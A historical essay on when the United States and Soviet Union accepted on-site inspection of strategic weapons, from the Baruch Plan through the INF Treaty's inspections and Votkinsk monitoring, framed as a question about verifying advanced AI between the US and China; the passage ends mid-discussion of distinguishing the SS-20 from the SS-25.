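# When great powers accepted intrusive verification of their strategic programs, and whether AI could meet the same conditions

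## What inspection on a rival's territory involves, and how long it was refused

In arms control, verification means finding out whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Governments do much of this from outside, by photographing each other's territory from satellites, following missile tests by radar, intercepting signals and recording ground tremors with seismometers. Diplomats have called these methods national technical means since the treaties of the 1970s. In an on-site inspection, foreign officials enter a facility under rules both sides agreed in advance, and count, measure or simply watch.

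For four decades after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms for on-site inspection of their strategic programs, the weapons programs each considered central to its security and its standing against the other. Between 1987 and 1993 they signed a series of agreements that allowed foreign inspectors into missile bases, nuclear test sites and chemical plants. There are several explanations for the change, and knowing which is right would help in judging whether the United States and China could ever check each other's work on advanced AI.

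### What outside observers can and cannot settle

Satellites are good at observing large, fixed objects such as missile silos, airfields and radars, but poor at showing what is inside a building. In July 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that Soviet officials had shown him overhead photographs of airfields and factories, and that he could not tell from them what the planes were for or what the factories made. Thompson's cable appears in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talk.

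By 1987 American satellites were far better, but much of the difficulty remained. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Thomas Dewey (1987) described what they missed. American analysts were still unsure whether the SS-18, a heavy Soviet missile, carried ten warheads, fourteen or more. Satellites showed canisters and garages for the SS-20, a 56-foot mobile missile, but estimates of the spare missiles ranged from one to five per launcher. Dewey imagined Moscow accepting an American estimate of 440 SS-20 launchers when it really had 800. A treaty to halve the force would then leave 400 launchers where the Americans expected 220. The 800 was hypothetical, and Dewey was arguing against a treaty he thought too weak, but his arithmetic is right, and a percentage cut means very little without a sound starting count.

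Instruments abroad can detect a nuclear test in the air, under water or in space, but an underground test shows up mainly as a tremor. In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Arthur Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, recalled telling his Soviet counterpart that distant instruments alone could not positively identify a nuclear event. A country that wanted to cheat could also muffle the shock by firing the device in a large cavity. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control for AI, calls this technique real but says its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

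Letting inspectors in settles some of these questions. An inspector who looks into a canister knows whether it holds a missile, but learns nothing about a canister in a shed a thousand miles away. Thomas Halsted, who had left the US arms control agency, wrote in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* (January 1988) that inspections might lower confidence. If satellites raised a suspicion and inspectors then found nothing, officials in Washington would wonder whether the Soviets had moved the evidence.

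### The kinds of inspection

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Federation of American Scientists describes several kinds of inspection that the two sides used. In baseline inspections, held in July and August 1988, each side's teams toured the other's listed sites and compared the declared numbers of missiles and launchers with what they found. In elimination inspections, each side watched the other destroy its weapons. From September 1988, for example, Soviet inspectors watched American crews destroy Pershing missiles at an army ammunition plant in Texas. Closeout inspections then confirmed that a site had stopped its missile work.

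In a short-notice inspection, a team could announce a visit to a former missile base and check that no missiles had come back. Each side could make twenty such visits a year for the first three years, then fifteen, then ten until 2001. Portal monitoring is continuous. Up to thirty Americans stayed outside the gates of the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, where workers had assembled the SS-20, to check that no vehicle leaving it carried a banned missile.

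All of these apply to listed sites, but a challenge inspection can go to an unlisted one. Dewey argued for such inspections on the grounds that a missile plant can be small and pass for an ordinary factory, so inspecting the known plants proves little about unknown ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a government that suspects a pesticide works of making nerve agent can request a short-notice inspection there, whether or not the owner's government declared the site.

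Safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspection visits used in civil nuclear power to show that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium from its declared use. At a plant that recovers plutonium from spent reactor fuel, for example, an inspector compares the operator's books with measurements of the stock, then seals the store until the next visit.

### From the Baruch Plan to Open Skies

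The first American proposal went further than any later treaty. Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic plant in the world, license and inspect the rest, survey uranium deposits and send its staff freely in and out. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

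The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later that the order should be reversed, with governments first banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones, as Walter Bedell Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, summarized the speech. In July Gromyko told a UN committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that in October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union held a veto. So by the end of 1946 Moscow had accepted inspection only in a form it could block. The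 commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposals went no further. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. If he was right, no inspection clause would have made a difference.

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a less intrusive scheme called Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev called it an "espionage plot", according to History.com's article *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*. American U-2 aircraft photographed the Soviet Union anyway, until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960 and the Paris summit collapsed.

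### Three inspections against seven

By then the argument had moved to nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing for nearly three years from 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. According to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defense research organization CNA, doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing and competition for world opinion troubled the talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

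The dispute came to center on the number of inspections. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviets proposed three a year in August 1960, against an American suggestion of twenty, and withdrew the whole idea in November 1961, charging that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". Dean explained that the American figure came from a formula of one inspection for every five tremors that nobody could identify. Soviet scientists claimed there were no more than 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which gave at most twelve inspections; the American maximum of twenty corresponded to 100 tremors.

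In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections. He believed that Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that Washington would accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already a cut from twelve to twenty. Dean said he had answered "emphatically no" to two or three. In March 1963 the American delegation acknowledged that there might have been some misunderstanding, in a statement Tubby sent to Washington (*Disto 1129 from Geneva*). By then the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviets still would not go above three.

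A compromise of five inspections a year would probably not have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. Dean wanted an international commission to have the right to inspect after any suspicious tremor. Kuznetsov spoke of "invitational" inspections, and the paper he read aloud was so hedged that Dean could not tell whether inspectors could insist on a visit. Khrushchev also implied that they should visit only earthquake zones, and Kennedy objected that a tremor where earthquakes seldom happen was the most suspicious kind. Dean also worried that a government with only two or three inspections a year would always hold some back, and so in practice would have one. Daley thinks that neither three nor seven came from a seismologist, and that each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could tolerate. Given the formula, that is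 a little too strong for the earlier American figures, but it fits the drop from twenty to seven.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported the exchange in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no thought of spying, Khrushchev compared the promise to that of a cat who says he will eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Three weeks later the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which did not require inspectors. They continued testing underground.

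The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced agreements in 1972 and 1979, avoided the dispute over on-site inspection by limiting things that satellites could see. Dewey explains that SALT negotiators counted launchers because counting warheads would have required the inspections that Moscow refused. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or to hide forbidden work from them. Soviet secrecy was not the only reason for relying on these means. Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, testified that he would choose them over on-site inspection for monitoring that treaty, because inspections could raise ambiguities of their own. The 1972 limits left both sides free to add warheads to the missiles they already had, and both did.

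### Soviet fears and American motives

From 1955 the Soviet Union objected that inspection amounted to legalized spying. In 1962 the United States proposed to inspect Soviet territory zone by zone, in proportion to the weapons destroyed, so that a 30 percent cut would open 30 percent of the zones. Khrushchev told Thompson that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and the Americans could easily arrange to see them all. Also, nobody could verify a 30 percent cut without knowing the total.

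Thompson suspected that Khrushchev also wanted to conceal how weak his forces were, and thought this reason "probably more important". Sergei Khrushchev, in *Nikita Khrushchev’s son remembers a great turning point of the Cold War*, says the same of his father's refusal in 1955. He writes that his father feared the West might strike if it found out how little there was to hide. A son's memoir and an ambassador's guess are each thin evidence, but they come from opposite sides and agree. Khrushchev did offer limited inspection at the July 1963 meeting, proposing to exchange inspectors at railway junctions, ports and airfields to guard against surprise attack, but he said no when Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included.

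American officials knew that a Soviet refusal could be useful. In a June 1946 cable, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) suggested offering to discuss control of all weapons in return for unhampered inspection of military sites. If the Soviets refused, he wrote, the offer would expose their pretensions. He added that the United States must mean it, and his cable was only an embassy's proposal. Eisenhower's Open Skies plan is the better-known case. According to the History.com article, he later said he knew the Soviets would never accept it and expected the refusal to make them look like the obstacle, but the article gives the remark at second hand. A scholarly study, *Open Skies*, credits him with two aims, to test Soviet seriousness and, if the plan succeeded, to see behind the secrecy. In October 1955 he also told the Soviet premier, Nikolai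 Bulganin, that he would accept the Soviet plan for ground inspection teams alongside the flights, according to an American chronology in an archive kept by ICAAD. This looks like good faith, but if he was sure of a refusal, he risked little by adding to the offer.

The charge fits the test-ban talks less well. The United States lowered its demand from twenty inspections a year to seven, which negotiators who wanted a refusal would have had no reason to do. Kennedy did have to satisfy Congress, and he told Khrushchev so. Demands could also shrink when acceptance came near. Dewey records that on 24 August 1987, a month after Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on the INF missiles, the Reagan administration cut back its own list of inspections. The cut makes sense if the longer list had been partly for show, but equally if American officials had begun to picture Soviet inspectors in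 their own plants.

### The agreements that opened the sites

Six arrangements let inspectors in. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, is the only one whose inspectors came from partner states and not from a rival. China is a party to only one of the six, the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Arrangement | Date | Parties | Sites opened | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom safeguards | Signed 1957, in force 1958 | France and five other founders; Britain from 1973 | Civil nuclear plants and material | Staff of the European Commission |
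| INF Treaty | Signed 1987, in force 1988 | United States, Soviet Union | Missile bases, destruction sites, the gates of one former missile plant on each side | Each other's officials |
| Joint Verification Experiment | August and September 1988 | United States, Soviet Union | Nuclear test sites in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk, for one explosion each | Each other's scientists and technicians |
| START I | Signed 1991, in force 1994 | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan) | Bases for long-range missiles, submarines and bombers | Each other's officials |
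| Cooperative Threat Reduction | From 1991 | United States as payer; Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Sites for dismantling weapons and storing nuclear material | American officials and contractors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993, in force 1997 | Most of the world's states, among them the United States, Russia and China | Chemical weapons stocks, destruction plants, parts of the civil chemical industry | Staff of an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |

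There are five main explanations of why governments agreed to these arrangements, and some of the cases fit more than one.

- On the shared-danger view, leaders let inspectors in because both sides had come to fear the same catastrophe.
- The parity view puts it down to rough equality, in forces and in the burden of inspection, so that neither side gave up a lead by opening its sites.
- According to the information view, governments agreed where inspectors could check compliance without learning other secrets.
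- The bargaining-power view is that the states which accepted were weak, dependent on others or receiving money for it.
- Holders of the exemption view answer that great powers accepted only those inspections that left their most valued programs outside.

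## The view that a shared fear of war opened the sites

On the shared-danger view, both leaderships changed their minds about nuclear war. In 1963 Khrushchev was still weighing the value of inspections against the secrets inspectors might take home. By the mid-1980s, on this view, each side feared an unintended war more than it feared the other's inspectors. American governments had asked for inspections, with varying sincerity, since 1946, so the Soviet change most needs explaining.

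The fear of war peaked over missiles in Europe. In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, which had three accurate warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometers. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, and to offer talks at the same time. The talks produced no agreement. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November.

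### The war scare of 1983

Yuri Andropov ran the KGB, the Soviet security service, until 1982 and then led the country until his death in February 1984. In March 1981 he told KGB officers that their task was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published the speech from Ukrainian KGB files. The program that followed was called RYaN, from the Russian initials for nuclear missile attack. In February 1983 Moscow instructed KGB stations abroad to report on matters including evacuation plans for Western leaders, blood bank stocks and the activities of church leaders.

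From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff officers rehearsed the orders for using nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. In 1990 the US president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". This finding appears in the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). The Archive's editors say they know of no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, although many histories describe a world on the brink of war.

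Simon Miles searched East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet files for *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) and concluded that no senior official had expected an attack. RYaN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German allies that the fundamental decisions about it had yet to be made, and analysts did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Warsaw Pact forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day the NATO script turned to nuclear weapons. Commanders who suspected a disguised strike would have kept their forces on alert. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, spent its next meeting on domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, already a member, later said the exercise never came before the Politburo.

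Both camps cite Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces. He recalled that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff followed the exercise constantly, but also that commanders knew it was an exercise. Miles has the stronger argument about November 1983. His evidence is limited, since the KGB's archives remain largely closed and many of his witnesses spoke years later, when retired officers had some reason to remember their service as calm. But the story of a near-war depends mostly on Gordievsky, and nobody has found the telegram he described.

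The shared-danger view depends on leaders having feared an accidental war, not on war having nearly broken out in November. There is good evidence that they did, some of it in Miles. In June 1983 Andropov told Averell Harriman, the envoy who had heard Khrushchev withdraw his inspection offer twenty years earlier, that war might come through miscalculation, and called this danger the two countries' "common foe". In January he had complained to Hans-Jochen Vogel, a West German politician, that the man at the nuclear button could be a drunken American sergeant. Vogel was running for chancellor, and Andropov wanted West Germany to refuse the Pershings, so he had a political reason to say this. In 1981 Andropov had told the East German security minister privately that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. He expected them to build up an advantage and then use it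 to dictate terms.

### Reagan's reactions

Whether or not Moscow had been frightened, President Ronald Reagan came to believe that it had. A week after the exercise he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about an attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. In his memoirs he wrote that he realized that autumn that many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. He had other reasons to be thinking about nuclear war. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy a town in Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* reports that at about the same time, in his first briefing on the American war plans, he was told that even a winnable nuclear war would kill at least 60 million people.

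Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, draws on Miles's later book to argue that this mistaken belief was one reason Reagan sought a steadier relationship with Moscow. The diary makes the link plausible, although American intelligence told the government in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. Some of Reagan's views were older than the scare. He had proposed abolishing both sides' intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, and in his March 1983 speech calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire" he also looked forward to the end of all nuclear weapons. NATO had insisted since 1979 that any limits must be verifiable. So fear may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but his demand for inspectors came before it.

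### How long a Pershing II took to arrive

Andropov told Vogel that a Pershing II would reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from America. NATO's experts calculated fifteen to twenty. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, trace the difference to Soviet-bloc warning systems, which needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch. By NATO's estimate of the flight time, that would have left a leader in Moscow five to ten minutes to decide what to do. Several American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet command in a single strike, but they never persuaded their Soviet counterparts.

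In a private planning session before a summit, Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, described the Pershings as a gun pressed to the Soviet temple. Some 25 years later, he used almost the same image in *Q&A*, an interview with Lifflander (2012) for The Moscow Times, and added that the missiles had raised the risk of a war starting through an accident or technical fault. The similarity supports his later recollection.

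Moscow wanted the Pershings gone because it feared sudden destruction, and Soviet officers who supported the INF Treaty gave this as their reason. No SS-20 could reach the American mainland, and Washington mainly feared that the missile would make its European allies lose faith in American protection. Both governments feared that a war in Europe would grow into a general nuclear exchange, but Washington did not share Moscow's fear of sudden destruction.

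### Soviet planners and Chernobyl

Long before the Pershings arrived, some Soviet officers had stopped believing that a nuclear war could be won. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in a chapter of the volume by Gassert and colleagues, describe General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972 that tested the official plan for war in Europe, which called for advances of 150 kilometers a day. The studies found that troops could not advance even 50 kilometers a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that radiation would kill most of them. Planners kept the findings to themselves because party doctrine held that the socialist side would win any war, and official scenarios had to end in victory.

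In the spring of 1985 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, and a few colleagues were secretly drafting a program to abolish all nuclear weapons in three stages. They held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan at Geneva that November. Gorbachev announced the program in January 1986 and accepted on-site inspection as a means of verifying it.

The plan supports the shared-danger view, since it came from soldiers who knew what a nuclear war would do, but their motives were mixed. Abolition would have removed the Pershings and left the Warsaw Pact with more tanks and troops than NATO. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control specialist, wrote that Akhromeyev had counted on this advantage if the Americans accepted. Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev, said that the drafters expected the Americans to refuse, and that Gorbachev adopted the plan partly to trap his own generals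 into supporting deep cuts.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. Gorbachev told Soviet television viewers on 14 May that the accident showed what an abyss nuclear war would open, and he extended the Soviet halt to nuclear tests. Twenty years later he wrote that Chernobyl had opened his eyes as nothing else had, and that a single SS-18 missile could hold the equivalent of a hundred such disasters. These statements are direct evidence of what he felt, but weaker evidence of why he accepted inspection, because he had already accepted inspectors in principle three months before the accident. Chernobyl probably made him more determined, and it embarrassed a government that had at first concealed the explosion, but it is an inference that these effects led to the opening of missile bases.

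### From Stockholm to the double zero

The first binding Soviet commitment came in September 1986 in Stockholm, where thirty-five states had been negotiating since 1984 to reduce the risk of surprise attack in Europe. Under the agreement, a state could demand to inspect military activity anywhere between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and the host could not refuse. Inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year. Khrushchev had also offered at most three in the test-ban talks, but his officials had spoken of inspections by invitation. Akhromeyev himself had gone to Stockholm in August to announce that Moscow would accept inspections. A year later, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

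Of all the steps, Stockholm fits the shared-danger view best. Its rules dealt with exercises that an opponent might mistake for an attack. Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defense minister, had complained in Pravda on 19 November 1983 that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment. Two months before the Able Archer exercise, however, governments had already agreed to hold the Stockholm conference, so the exercise did not prompt it. The inspections also covered troops and tanks, not missile factories.

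At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev accepted most of Reagan's 1981 proposal on intermediate-range missiles. He stopped demanding that British and French weapons count against the American total, and he agreed to cut or even eliminate the Soviet missiles in Asia. These concessions depended on a deal over long-range weapons and on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's program for a missile shield based partly in space. Reagan would not limit SDI, and the summit ended without an agreement.

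The package lasted four more months. In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. Members of the group told Akhromeyev that the package would block all progress. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memorandum recommending that he untie it. The Politburo agreed the next day. Gromyko formally made the suggestion, although Gorbachev had probably settled the matter beforehand. Every member present spoke in favor, including the defense minister, Sergei Sokolov.

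Negotiations on verification moved quickly after that. The Americans presented a draft treaty on 4 March, and later that month Soviet officials announced that they would accept inspections at any time and anywhere, which was more than the United States would accept on its own soil. On 14 April Gorbachev met the American secretary of state, George Shultz, in Moscow. The National Security Archive (2019), which published a record of the talk, judges that Gorbachev offered deeper and more comprehensive verification than the United States was prepared for. He also agreed to include shorter-range missiles and accepted the American principle that both sides should have equal rights. Two days later he told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty" and, according to the archive, did not mention the concessions on shorter-range missiles.

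One of those concessions angered the Soviet military. The Oka, which NATO called the SS-23, was a new mobile missile that the army had tested only to 400 kilometers, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Gorbachev gave it up without consulting Akhromeyev, who joined the meeting with Shultz only after the two men had finished discussing the missile. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of them. Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". At the end of May a young West German landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Savranskaya and Blanton found in a Soviet defense official's papers that on 16 October 1987, six months after Gorbachev had offered to open everything, the committee that prepared arms control decisions considered a note stating that a version of the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometers and advising that the Americans not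 be told.

On 12 June NATO adopted what it called the double zero, a ban on both the longer-range and the shorter-range classes of missile. On 9 July Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would accept the ban worldwide, in Asia as well as Europe, and the public announcement followed two weeks later. He conceded that the Soviet Union would destroy more missiles than the United States, but argued that the aim was to clear Europe of nuclear weapons and that including the shorter-range missiles would "deliver a blow" to the Pershing IA missiles in West Germany.

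The National Security Archive's summaries of the Politburo sessions of February, April and July record what the leaders conceded and how they explained the concessions to one another, mostly in terms of restarting the talks, European opinion and American behavior. The summaries mention no debate about why foreign inspectors had become tolerable. Gorbachev's own words make clear that he wanted the Pershings removed and the arms race stopped. It is reasonable to infer from this that fear of war made him willing to admit inspectors, but he does not say so in any document quoted here.

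### What else could explain the turn

Yakovlev's memorandum is the hardest document to reconcile with the shared-danger view. In it he made the fullest case for untying the package, and according to the archive he argued from American politics rather than Soviet security. He wrote that the right wing had great influence in the administration and that the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, had badly weakened Reagan. If Gorbachev wanted any arms control agreement before Reagan left office, he needed to make a bold offer soon. Yakovlev added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear tests, on 26 February, and that a new initiative would limit the damage to its reputation in Europe.

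Still, a memorandum about timing is weak evidence of why Gorbachev wanted a treaty. He had been saying for more than a year that nuclear war would be a disaster, so Yakovlev only had to persuade him to give up a bargaining position, and American politics was the relevant subject for that. The memorandum does rule out the simplest version of the view, that a new scare in early 1987 produced the decision.

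The order of events is a bigger problem for this view. Soviet fear peaked in 1983 and was followed by the walkout, new SS-20 bases and a public campaign against the American missiles. The concessions came as fear of the Americans was falling. On 18 January 1986 Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had recognized that there was no risk in disarming, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. Savranskaya and Blanton also describe a sense of threat that gave way to trust after the summits of 1985 and 1986. The view can still fit these events if it distinguishes fear of the enemy from fear of the weapons. A leader who thinks his rival is planning an attack will hide his weaknesses, as Khrushchev did. He can accept inspectors more easily if he thinks that his rival is no more eager for war than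 he is, but that the weapons themselves might start one. On this reading, fear of the weapons had to outlast fear of the enemy, so alarm about AI may not be enough to bring Washington and Beijing to accept inspections while they still fear each other.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's staff paper *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (March 1988) instead credited American persistence and allied solidarity. The agency was praising its own government's policy, but it was partly right, because without the Pershings Moscow would have had much less to gain from a treaty. However, pressure alone does not explain the timing well. In the year after the walkout, the Soviet Union started more than ten new SS-20 bases, the most in any year since 1977. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had the opposite of its intended effect.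 Pressure also does not explain why Gorbachev offered more verification than the Americans had asked for.

The Soviet economy was also under strain. Gorbachev believed that the arms race was ruining it, and in the same diary entry Chernyaev wrote that reviving the country meant freeing it from that burden. This only partly explains the INF Treaty, because the treaty covered a small part of the arsenal and destroying the Oka missiles was expensive. The savings would have to come from the agreement to halve long-range forces that Gorbachev hoped to sign next, and he saw the INF Treaty partly as a step toward it. Washington later paid the Soviet Union's successors to open their sites, but nobody was paying the Soviet Union to do so in 1987.

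A change of Soviet leader explains more than the shared danger, which changed little between 1983 and 1987. In 1983 Andropov faced the same missiles as Gorbachev and warned of accidental war in much the same terms, but he offered cuts only if no American missiles came to Europe. The General Staff's studies had sat unused since the early 1970s. Gorbachev promoted Yakovlev, Chernyaev and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, learned from foreign visitors, and overrode the generals when they objected. The two explanations are compatible, since a new leader still needs a reason to act, and Gorbachev's reasons included the danger. But a theory that depends on who is in office is of limited use for prediction.

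In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that scientists and physicians who kept up contacts across the Cold War divide brought Western thinking about test bans, missile defense and verification to the Soviet leadership. Because the Soviet system was so centralized, few outsiders reached the top leaders, but ideas that reached them could quickly become policy. His best evidence on inspection comes from nuclear testing. In July 1986, American seismologists working with a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up instruments around the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. They worked under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had helped arrange. The project put Americans with measuring equipment near a strategic site, without disastrous results, two months before the Stockholm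 agreement.

Some evidence on missile defense also supports Evangelista. Savranskaya and Blanton credit Velikhov and the space scientist Roald Sagdeev, neither of whom thought SDI would work, with helping to calm Gorbachev's fear of it. Without that, he could hardly have untied the package. Some writers also credit Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, who argued for a separate INF treaty at a Moscow forum in mid-February 1987, shortly after his release from internal exile. But the internal documents suggest that the decision itself had a different origin. The memorandum that persuaded Gorbachev in February was a response to a visit by Kissinger, Vance and their companions, who had come to Moscow as politicians.

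## The view that equal forces and equal inspections made it acceptable

In 1962 and 1963, when Khrushchev refused to let inspectors near his missile bases, the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States. By 1987, when Gorbachev let them in, the two long-range arsenals were about the same size. On the parity view, this shift in the balance explains the change in Soviet policy. A weaker state that admits inspectors shows its rival how few weapons it has and where they are, while a stronger state that agrees to equal limits gives up its lead. Once their forces are equal, neither has much to lose, provided each side accepts the same kind of inspection it imposes on the other.

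The INF Treaty fits poorly with the claim about equal forces, because the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report from the Pentagon body that ran the American inspections, lists 718 SS-12s, 654 SS-20s, 239 SS-23s, 149 old SS-4s and 86 others on the Soviet side. The Americans gave up 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 Pershing IAs. The gap in warheads was wider, because each SS-20 carried three and each American missile carried one.

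The result, however, was equal, because both sides ended with none. The negotiators also cared about equality during the destruction, because neither government was willing to be the last to disarm. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American agency, a rule for the last months of the destruction said that by the autumn of 1990 neither side could keep more launchers in the field than it needed for 171 warheads. For the Soviet Union this meant 57 SS-20s.

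A complete ban was also easier to check than a limit. After mid-1991 a single banned missile found anywhere would be a violation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) pointed out, whereas the treaty on long-range weapons then under negotiation would require inspectors to count the weapons that remained.

### The same rules on both sides

President Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker and former attaché in Moscow, led it. In 1985, a Soviet sentry had shot and killed an officer under Lajoie's command near an empty tank shed in East Germany. Three years later, Lajoie took a team to Kapustin Yar, a Soviet missile test center, to watch the Soviets destroy an SS-20. Lajoie recalls in *The INF Treaty* that when it began to rain, several of his inspectors stepped inside the missile's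 canister to keep dry.

Inspections of missile bases followed the same steps in both countries. A team of up to ten people flew to an agreed airport. In the baseline round the team leader named the site only after landing, and the hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors had 24 hours to look into any building or vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. They brought tape measures and scales. Only the hosts could take photographs, which they did at the inspectors' request, and each side kept a copy. At the end both team leaders signed the report.

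The agency's count for the first six years shows how the two sides used these rights.

| Type of inspection, July 1988 to June 1994 | By the United States | By the Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring at plant gates | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

The monitoring figures do not count separate visits, because the teams at the gates were always there. The totals in the short-notice row match the treaty's yearly quotas, which add up to 105 by the middle of 1994, so both governments used every visit they were allowed.

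In the baseline and closeout rows, the Americans made more than three times as many inspections because they had more to inspect. Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites open to inspection, against 31 American sites in Western Europe and the United States. Lajoie said at one point that he had 87 people inspecting in the Soviet Union while his Soviet counterpart had 41 at American bases. Soviet officers therefore spent much more of their time as escorts. Moscow accepted equal rules and the larger burden that came with having more missiles.

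### Votkinsk and the missile that looked like another

Portal monitoring went further than any of the visits. Each side could keep thirty inspectors outside one of the other's plants for three to thirteen years. The inspectors could also walk along the fence but could not enter the plant.

The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. Its plant had assembled the SS-12, the SS-20 and the SS-23. It was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover and that was hard to tell apart from the SS-20. Their first stages looked much the same, and their canisters were close in size and weight. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but an inspector who could not see the number of stages inside a sealed canister had to detect a 20-centimeter difference in the length of the second stage, which was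 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25.

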